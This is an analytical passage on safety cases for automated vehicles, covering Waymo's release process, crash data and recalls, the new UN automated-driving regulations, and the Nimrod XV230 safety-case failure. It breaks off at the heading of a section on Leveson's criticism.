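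Suppose the recorded events come from 20 million miles of driving, and the new software has 16 injury collisions when Waymo simulates them. The predicted rate is 0.8 per million miles, which is 80% below a human benchmark of 4. If the simulator misses half of the collisions, the true rate is 1.6, only 60% below the benchmark. The reviewers therefore consider how confident they are in the difference from the benchmark. They also check whether the release is worse than earlier ones and how it behaves in particular types of encounter. Replaying old events can also miss conflicts that the new software would drive into but the old software never met.

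### Blocked roads and rare severe crashes

A car could do well on both collision criteria by stopping needlessly, so the impeded progress criterion sets target rates for improper stops, slowing and strandings (when staff have to retrieve the car). The reviewers look separately at stops near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, trips the car could not finish, and collisions that its stops might cause.

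An average rate of stops can be misleading when many cars stop for the same reason. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that Waymo's robotaxis halted in San Francisco traffic during widespread power outages in December 2025, causing gridlock. A hundred stops in one hour could close several roads, yet they would produce the same monthly rate as a hundred stops scattered across a city over a month, which would hardly matter.

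The high-severity assessment deals with situations that could seriously injure someone, whether the robotaxi or another road user starts the conflict. Reviewers check how many of the foreseeable situations they have covered and how well the software performs in them. In one study, which Waymo describes on its safety data page, researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

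Reviewers also have to judge how many kinds of dangerous situations nobody has thought of, and one clue is how often new kinds turn up. Suppose testers have recorded 500 dangerous events of 60 kinds, and 10 of those kinds have occurred only once. The Good–Turing formula, a standard statistical estimate, gives a chance of about 10 in 500, or 2%, that the next event will be of a new kind. That estimate applies only while conditions stay the same, so it is no longer a good guide once the cars start to use freeways.

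### Why the risks do not add up to one number

Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into a single figure. They argue this only briefly, but a hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose a release has a predicted 0.6 injury crashes and 30 improper stops per million miles, one bug that could cause a severe crash in an unlikely situation, and one weakness that a hacker might exploit.

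To add up these risks, Waymo would have to convert each into expected injuries. It could do this with some confidence for the crashes. For the stops, it would need to know how often blocking an ambulance leads to a death. For the bug, it would need to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and the hacking risk depends on whether anyone tries. The total could be mostly guesswork, even though it would look precise. It could also count some harm twice, because a collision with a stopped robotaxi belongs under both impeded progress and predicted collisions.

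Waymo instead sets the results side by side and forms an overall judgement, which Favarò and colleagues call "signal-based evaluation". Anyone who approves the invented release has still decided that its low crash rate makes up for its stops and its bug. That trade-off needs a written explanation, because an overall judgement has no written weights to record it, as a single number would.

### The steering committee and the safety board

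Each criterion has an owner, a Waymo specialist who recommends its target and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior Waymo leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The safety board, whose members also work for Waymo, then makes the final decision. It also approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each round of evaluation.

The board can approve a release with conditions. It might exclude dense fog, start with part of the fleet, limit the total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another. A mileage limit caps the expected harm, though it doesn't make any single trip safer. At 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, a limit of 10 million miles means about 7 expected crashes, compared with 70 for a limit of 100 million.

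No criterion takes formal priority over the others, and a single poor result seldom decides whether a release is approved, though single events have blocked or restricted deployments. In IDx-DR's trial, by contrast, a lower confidence limit below 75% would have meant failure regardless of the other findings. Waymo's reviewers can consider evidence that no threshold captures. They can also explain away a bad result more easily, so a good package would list every missed target with the reason for approving the release anyway.

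Outsiders can't tell how much Waymo uses that room, because Favarò and colleagues withhold the targets and quantitative benchmarks. For example, they print a frequency threshold in the high-severity criterion as ">X%". They refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets. They argue that industry and regulators must agree on which measures to use before they can agree on minimum values. This is a fair reason not to propose limits for the whole industry, but it doesn't explain why Waymo could not publish its own.

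### The safety case and the TÜV SÜD audit

The release criteria are part of a larger safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes its structure. The case's top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from Waymo's driverless taxi service, which includes remote assistance and roadside help as well as the driving software. The case divides hazards into architectural ones, such as a failed sensor; behavioural ones, which arise from how the car drives; and operational ones, which arise in running the service.

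The criteria help the safety board decide whether a release is good enough, but Waymo also has to justify the criteria themselves in its safety case. Each of the twelve criteria forms a branch of the case, with claims that the criterion is reasonable and that Waymo's method can measure it. For collision avoidance testing, for example, a sceptical reader would want arguments that the simulated conflicts resemble real ones and that NIEON is a suitable reference.

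Waymo's reviewers examine the case's argument from the top down and its evidence from the bottom up, then confirm that staff have put the documented methods into practice. The team that writes the case is separate from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. In the 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues say they are presenting methods, not results, so the public can see how Waymo organises its argument but not the full set of claims and evidence.

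In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme. According to Waymo, the auditors reviewed its policies for creating claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. TÜV SÜD found that the programme met ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 and followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases. It also audited Waymo's remote assistance, which included a site visit of several days.

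Waymo's account of the audit mentions no assessment of vehicle safety, no driving tests, and no check of whether the release targets were strict enough. A company could also meet ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 with weak evidence. The audit gives good reason to think that Waymo follows an orderly process, but the claim that its cars are safe needs other support.

### How many miles would be enough

The distance the cars have driven without harm could help support a release decision. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was below that of human drivers.

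The calculation applies the rule of three to miles, dividing 3 by the fatality rate to get the distance needed. American drivers' fatality rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance is 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

Even a fleet with half the human fatality rate would have only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

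Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, very close to the RAND figure. It does not yet report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Its total also combines many software versions, while RAND's calculation assumes one unchanging system.

The total had passed 220 million miles by March, according to Quartz (2026), so the fleet drove at most about 51 million miles in the next three months. Even if one version had driven all those miles without a death, the upper bound on its fatality rate would be 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. A developer that updates its software every few months can't wait to accumulate enough miles on each version to establish its fatality rate. It has to argue that results from older versions still apply, or rely on other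 evidence.

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. The human benchmark for injury crashes in Waymo's cities is 3.77 per million miles, so a fleet with no injury crashes could show a lower rate after about 800,000 miles.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its record with human drivers on several outcomes, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
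|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deploys | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA. It calculates human crash rates from police records and estimated mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Crashes are more common in dense areas, so Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police.

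Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%, and the estimated number of injury crashes avoided would fall from 841 to roughly 510. In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming that each crash would have hurt at least one person. The adjustment may well be right, but 841 is an estimate that depends on it, not a minimum.

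The figure for serious injuries is uncertain because the number of crashes is small. It implies about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A long-run average of almost nine could plausibly produce only three crashes, so the true reduction could be closer to 85%. Waymo also needs a police report to count a crash as serious, and a few missing reports could noticeably change such a small count.

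The average driver is arguably a low standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. Waymo uses a sober, attentive reference driver in testing, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can still compare its cars with newer vehicles. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% below those of all vehicles and 90% below those of recent models, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

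Empty cars are another complication, because they have no passengers to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to account for most of the result.

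Waymo has a stake in these figures, so an outside analysis is valuable. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they counted 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

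IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The results for all police-reportable crashes varied much more between cities. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers still depended on Waymo for the mileage, which it publishes voluntarily, and their data include no software released after 2024. Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on city streets.

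They are less useful for checking Waymo's release process. To test Waymo's predictions, an outsider would need the rate it forecast for each release and the rate that followed. The data page compares Waymo with human drivers, not with its own forecasts.

### Recalls after release

A car can break an important rule many times before anyone is hurt, and until then the fault won't show up in crash statistics. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that some cars slowed or stopped, then drove on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo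 said it had made updates.

A year later, NHTSA was still examining whether the repair had worked. It opened a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 and noted that most reported incidents had occurred after the repair, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's fleet was driving more miles and schools may have been watching more closely, so the timing alone does not prove the repair failed. A better measure would compare the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally before and after the update. The comparison with human drivers is also the wrong standard, because the law requires every driver to stop.

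Waymo filed further recalls in 2026. In May, it reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for an impassable flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The filing came after an empty robotaxi met a flooded stretch of road on 20 April. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that Waymo restricted the system's operations while it worked on a permanent repair.

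Waymo issued another recall because its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July, gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo restricted its freeway operations while it prepared a repair (CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*).

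The problem of closed freeway lanes came up again in November. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and that the company filed two more recalls days later. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department had found that three robotaxis drove into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and that another tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. One recall was for driving in closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, while another report gives 3,871, the same number as in the construction-zone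 recall. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a repair.

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, so its 271 million miles provided no benchmark for the roads where the closed-lane faults appeared. The pre-release review should have covered stopping for school buses and obeying police signals, because both fall under the rules of the road. Either the software passed tests that were too easy or too few, or the reviewers knew of a weakness and judged the risk acceptable. The first would call for better tests and the second for stricter release decisions. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the results for each criterion, which Waymo has not published.

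## The UN regulation on automated driving: a safety case required by law

Waymo chose to write a safety case and decides how much of it outsiders may see. In many countries, carmakers will soon have to submit a safety case to a government body before they can sell a self-driving car. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Both cover systems that do all the driving within their operating domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared the rules, said in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that their greatest significance was replacing fragmented national approaches with a common framework.

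### A binding regulation and a template

WP.29 adopted two instruments because its members belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington, explains the legal differences.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Examples of members | European Union, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
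| Legal effect | Binding on the countries that apply it, which also recognise one another's approvals | A template that each country may adopt, in whole or in part |
| Who examines the safety case | A type approval authority, which checks a vehicle model before sale | An assessor, depending on the country |

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that the rules will take effect in January 2027. The United Nations (2026) issued a legal notice on 30 July stating that Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, and that it will take effect on the day of adoption. That should be about 30 January 2027. Regulation 185 is formally a draft until then, although WP.29 has voted for it.

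The global technical regulation has no single date on which it becomes law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to notify WP.29 in writing if it can't. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the forum's papers. China's industry ministry had said the standard would add more detailed technical requirements to the global text (Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026)). The United States still has no federal safety rule for automated driving.

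### From prescribed tests to a safety case

The new approach replaces the kind of rule found in the older UN Regulation 157, which WP.29 adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and brakes by itself on a motorway while the driver stays ready to take over. Regulation 157 requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents, but it also prescribes track tests, such as stopping for an obstacle in the lane and responding to a car that cuts in.

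The 2020 text requires the automated car to avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in if the time to collision is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds when the other car crosses into the lane, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. The automated car then needs v/6 seconds to match the other car's speed, and the gap shrinks by v²/12 metres in that time, which is v/12 seconds of travel at the initial speed difference. The extra 0.35 seconds gives the system time to respond. At a difference of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A collision is therefore a failure if the other car cuts in 12 metres ahead, has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds and holds its speed.

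WP.29 could write such a formula because a car that stays in its lane on a motorway meets only a few kinds of conflict. A robotaxi in a city also meets cyclists, school buses, flooded roads and police officers directing traffic, and nobody has a formula for each of these. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

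The safety case does not replace every test. An earlier proposal would have let manufacturers use it to show that an automated vehicle meets existing rules on stability, but the working party approved removing that option in January 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Screening for ADS vehicles* (2026)). Engineers can already measure whether a vehicle skids, so there was little reason to accept an argument in place of a test.

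Some of the new duties are also absolute. Under the January 2026 draft of the global regulation, a car's driving "shall not cause collisions", and the car must remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Cruise robotaxi, which set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, would have broken the rule on remaining stationary. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade association, objects that this rule's wording seems to assume such an agent will arrive quickly everywhere.

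### What the manufacturer must supply

The manufacturer's package has to contain:

- a description of the system and its operating domain, such as the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive
- claims about its safety, each with an argument and evidence
- an analysis of the scenarios it could meet, with the method for finding and selecting them
- proof that any simulations are credible, with a statement of what each one can and can't represent
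- the system's responses to failures, such as a fallback manoeuvre, duplicate parts, backups of a different design or the withdrawal of some functions
- an account of the safety management system, meaning the company's processes for finding and controlling risks
- arrangements for monitoring the cars in service and reporting what happens

The scenario analysis must cover normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD is the operating domain). Assessors then check that virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough of the domain to support the claims, including conditions at and beyond its edges.

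The paragraphs of the regulation that Foretellix quotes imply that a mileage total is not enough by itself. A million miles on sunny motorways, for example, don't show how the car handles a flooded side street. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. The paragraphs don't support that conclusion, since real-world testing is one of the three sources of evidence.

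The regulation sets no numerical target for coverage. The manufacturer chooses and justifies both the measure and the target, and the assessor decides whether the result is reasonable. As with pairwise coverage of aircraft encounters, a figure of 95% is meaningless without the list of conditions it was calculated from, so assessors will need to examine that list first.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

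Most of the scenario evidence will probably come from simulation, because nobody can safely stage thousands of near-collisions on a road. Simulated results may be inaccurate if the models represent tyres, sensors, weather or other drivers badly. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a change from June 2026 that requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of programs that together produce a result) and identify its limitations.

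The usual way to check a simulation is to run the same event in the simulator and on a track and compare the results. Suppose a manufacturer does this for 30 emergency stops on a dry road, at speeds from 30 to 80 km/h, and the simulated stopping distance is never wrong by more than one metre. If a later simulation has the car stop 60 centimetres short of a pedestrian, the manufacturer shouldn't count it as a collision avoided, because the real car could travel a metre further and hit the pedestrian. A simulated stop three metres short would be much better evidence that the real car would stop in time. The 30 comparisons don't show how accurate the simulator is on a wet road or at 100 km/h, so the manufacturer's statement of limits should say that the simulation hasn't been validated for those conditions.

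Regulators had already begun to set such requirements elsewhere. Earlier EU rules on automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, include criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains, and a UN regulation on driver assistance has an annex on the credibility of simulations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation accepts the aim but calls the new requirements too prescriptive. It objects especially to documenting the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulator, and wants assessors to focus on whether the simulator's outputs are reliable. Comparisons with real tests are stronger evidence than staff qualifications, but they cover only the conditions tested. For other conditions, an assessor has to rely partly on the judgement of the people who built the model.

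### The competent and careful human driver

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This driver, like the reference driver in Waymo's tests, sets a higher standard than the average driver would, and the standard is qualitative.

Reaction time shows how much depends on the manufacturer's choices. Exponent's range for reaction time in the Cruise investigation was 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, and that it can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Once it is braking at that rate, it needs 10²/(2 × 7), or 7.1 metres, to stop.

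| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s | 11 m | 18.1 m | Stops in time |
| 1.6 s | 16 m | 23.1 m | Hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h |

An automated car that needed 21 metres would also hit the obstacle, but at a lower speed, so it would do worse than the quick driver and better than the slow one. Both drivers are plausible models of competence. Regulation 157 includes a driver model for cut-ins that allows 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Waymo's NIEON model is another option. Neither model covers everything a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside a parked ice-cream van before any child appears.

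WP.29's working party is preparing a guidance document that sets explanations and examples beside the legal text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it clarifies terms and covers in detail the operating domain, the structure of the safety case, confirmatory tests and in-service reports. In a proposed text, the careful driver standard is a general concept, and manufacturers would be asked to explain how they define and apply it, allowing for national differences (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). They may compare the system with a reference driver, assess whether it behaves as a careful driver would, or combine the two. No method is presumed better. Manufacturers that use data on real drivers must select and process the data appropriately, since a sample that includes drunk drivers would lower the standard.

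The table follows the requirement through an imaginary case for a motorway system. Only the first two rows come from the UN texts.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal text | The system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |
| Guidance | The manufacturer explains how it applies this concept |
| Claim | On dry motorways at up to 100 km/h, when another vehicle cuts in, the system avoids every collision that a sober, attentive reference driver would avoid |
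| Argument | The simulated cut-ins resemble those on the motorways where the cars will drive, and the simulator predicts braking accurately enough |
| Evidence | 5,000 simulated cut-ins with no avoidable collision, 40 of them repeated on a track, and recordings of 600 real cut-ins |
| Defeater | Only three of the recorded cut-ins involve a motorcycle |

By the rule of three, 5,000 clean trials put an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 on the rate of avoidable collisions, provided that the simulated cut-ins are independent and representative. If the simulations copy recordings that contain hardly any motorcycles, the bound doesn't apply to motorcycles. The manufacturer could collect more recordings, or test cut-ins by motorcycles separately. The claim also covers only one type of conflict. To satisfy the legal text, the manufacturer needs similar claims for pedestrians, roadworks and everything else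 the system could meet, and an argument that the list is reasonably complete.

### Who examines the case

Under Regulation 185, the type approval authority examines the package, or a technical service (a testing organisation that the authority designates) does so on its behalf. The examination consists of an audit of the safety management system, an assessment of the safety case and, if the authority wants them, confirmatory tests.

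The audit examines the company, and it is mainly useful after approval, because a safety case describes a particular version of the car and the software changes every few months. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports requiring both a management system and a safety case because structured processes help keep safety claims valid as the software is updated and the operating domain expands. An auditor might ask who decides that an update needs new tests, or follow a recent fault from the first report to the repair. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that regulating processes doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A company can indeed follow good procedures and still produce an unsafe car, as the limits of TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo suggest. That is a reason to assess the car's safety case as well, which the regulation requires.

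Confirmatory tests let the authority check some of the manufacturer's results for itself. Under a proposal described by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors choose the scenarios based on the system's design, its operating domain and the claims in the safety case. The tests may take place inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it, and some may be simulations. Under the global regulation, each country decides whether to carry out such tests.

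A few random tests would reveal little. If the system fails in 5% of scenarios, 20 tests chosen at random have a 64% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it fails in 1%, the chance is only 18%. An assessor who has read the safety case can do better by testing its weakest point, which in the motorway example is a motorcycle cutting in at 100 km/h.

In September 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment chapter. Until WP.29 decides, two authorities could reasonably check different things.

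### Reports from cars in service

After approval, the manufacturer must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical occurrences, and report periodically on broader trends. Cars must also carry a data recorder, and a June change to the global regulation requires recording images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Such images would have given officials a record of the Cruise collision that didn't depend on a video call.

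Consumer Reports wants American reports to include whether the car had left its operating domain, whether a system had failed, whether the car had asked a person to take over or had started moving to a minimal risk condition, and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants the miles driven, because a crash count means little without them; twelve crashes in 2 million miles is ten times the rate of twelve in 20 million.

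The Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears that the reporting thresholds in the January draft would produce many trivial reports. An injury counts if someone seeks medical attention, which the association says could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It adds that a car might need towing after a minor collision only because a sensor broke. These criticisms are fair, but reports of minor events can also give early warning of worse ones, as with Waymo's cars and school buses.

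European Commission researchers have tested indicators that could provide such warnings, using data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The data came from human drivers, so a manufacturer would have to show that the same indicators work for its own cars.

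Under guidance that the Commission proposed in May 2026, manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but wouldn't have to change the system each time (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). That is sensible when, for example, a car is hit from behind at a red light. It also gives the manufacturer discretion, so the authority should be able to see why the manufacturer closed an occurrence without changing the system.

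### Objections and replies

Both consumer advocates and carmakers complain that the rules leave too much room for interpretation. Consumer Reports argues that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria, because regulators couldn't establish whether a manufacturer had complied. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that nobody has defined how many scenarios are enough, so manufacturers face an "infinite test space". It would prefer to rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, but that is no easier to measure.

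Supporters can reply that precise tests would soon be out of date, and that manufacturers would design their cars to pass them. AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, favours performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. The guidance should reduce differences in interpretation, but it will probably arrive late. The working party sent it to WP.29 for possible adoption in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). The guidance also lets each manufacturer choose its own model of a careful driver, so authorities may still accept different standards until they have compared some real cases.

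A more serious problem is that some authorities are less able than others to judge a safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation claims that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity for assessments this deep. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries recognise one another's approvals, so a weak assessment in one country could let a car into many others. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to apply where the assessment is least demanding. The regulation sets requirements for authorities' competence. When Switzerland asked whether these also apply to countries that receive an approval granted elsewhere, the British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it (GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026)).

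That answer is practical, since few countries could staff a full assessment team, but it means that everyone depends on the first authority's work. WP.29's working party has set up a workshop where countries can exchange interpretations and good practice, which first met on 15 October 2026. It would help more if authorities also reviewed some of one another's decisions.

Access to company data is the third point of dispute. A full safety case reveals design choices, test methods and suppliers, and American carmakers fear that competitors could learn from it or that lawyers could use it against them in court. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asks for confidentiality agreements and redacted public versions. It also opposes government approval before sale in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Consumer Reports counters that a safety case could become a "self-attestation"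 without independent evaluation. Confidentiality agreements would address most of the industry's concern about trade secrets and still let an assessor see the evidence. The public would see much less, so redacted versions should at least include the claims, the acceptance criteria and the known limitations.

Some developers now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to steering, which may make the assessor's work harder. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements, because outsiders can see little of how they reach a decision, may be unable to reproduce it, and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. A manufacturer can still test such a car from the outside, but will find it harder to argue that success in one scenario means success in another. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final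 drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

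## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that failed

British military regulations have required safety cases for aircraft since September 2002, much as Regulation 185 will require them for self-driving cars. One of the first covered the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft with no AI on board. The Ministry of Defence and BAE Systems, the aerospace company responsible for the design, completed the safety case in 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

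*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Critics of safety cases and many of their defenders still cite this accident in their arguments.

### A fire with no broken part

Three design decisions brought together the fuel and the heat that caused the fire. In about 1969, the Nimrod's makers fitted a duct that carried hot air from the engines. In about 1979, they added an air-conditioning system that drew on this duct, which kept the duct hot during flight. In about 1989, they made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature. During refuelling, fuel could overflow through a valve, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep into the bay that contained the duct.

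Haddon-Cave judged this overflow the most likely source of the fuel, and a leaking coupling between two pipes the next most likely. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that, if the fuel did overflow, every part may have worked as designed. Similarly, the Cruise robotaxi's design was inadequate although nothing in it had broken.

The people who prepared the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. By the rule of three, 30 years without such a fire would still be compatible with one every ten years across the fleet. The relevant record was only about 15 years long, because permanent refuelling equipment and the hot duct had been together only since about 1989. Fifteen years without a fire are compatible with one every five years. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but the aircraft were getting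 older and flying more demanding missions. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod.

### What the safety case contained

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

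BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", with work still to do, and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The Military Aviation Authority confirms the first figure and gives the second as "over 30%". The two groups overlap, so the percentages should not be added. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both.

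Several of the statements about that risk were false.

| Statement in the safety case | The facts | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | The bay had neither | Anyone who looked inside |
| The duct is in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight | Aircrew |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others | Maintenance staff |
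| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Anyone with the maintenance records |

At one leak per million hours, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. The rate may have been per coupling, not per aircraft, which would narrow the gap, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls it far too optimistic. The safety case also left out the route fuel could take from the refuelling valve to the bay, although crews had seen fuel behave this way before.

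The errors went uncorrected because the people who knew the aircraft never saw the safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that very few of the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base knew the document existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

### Three organisations and no effective check

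At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated hazard H73 "Tolerable".

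The Nimrod safety case failed even though it had an expert author, a customer with its own safety staff and an independent adviser. A list of reviewers in an evidence package is therefore weak evidence of review. The package should also record which documents each reviewer read, what they challenged and what changed as a result.

Audits can miss the same problem. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. Years earlier, a former railway inspector had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo, as Waymo describes it, also mainly examined process.

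### Leveson's criticism

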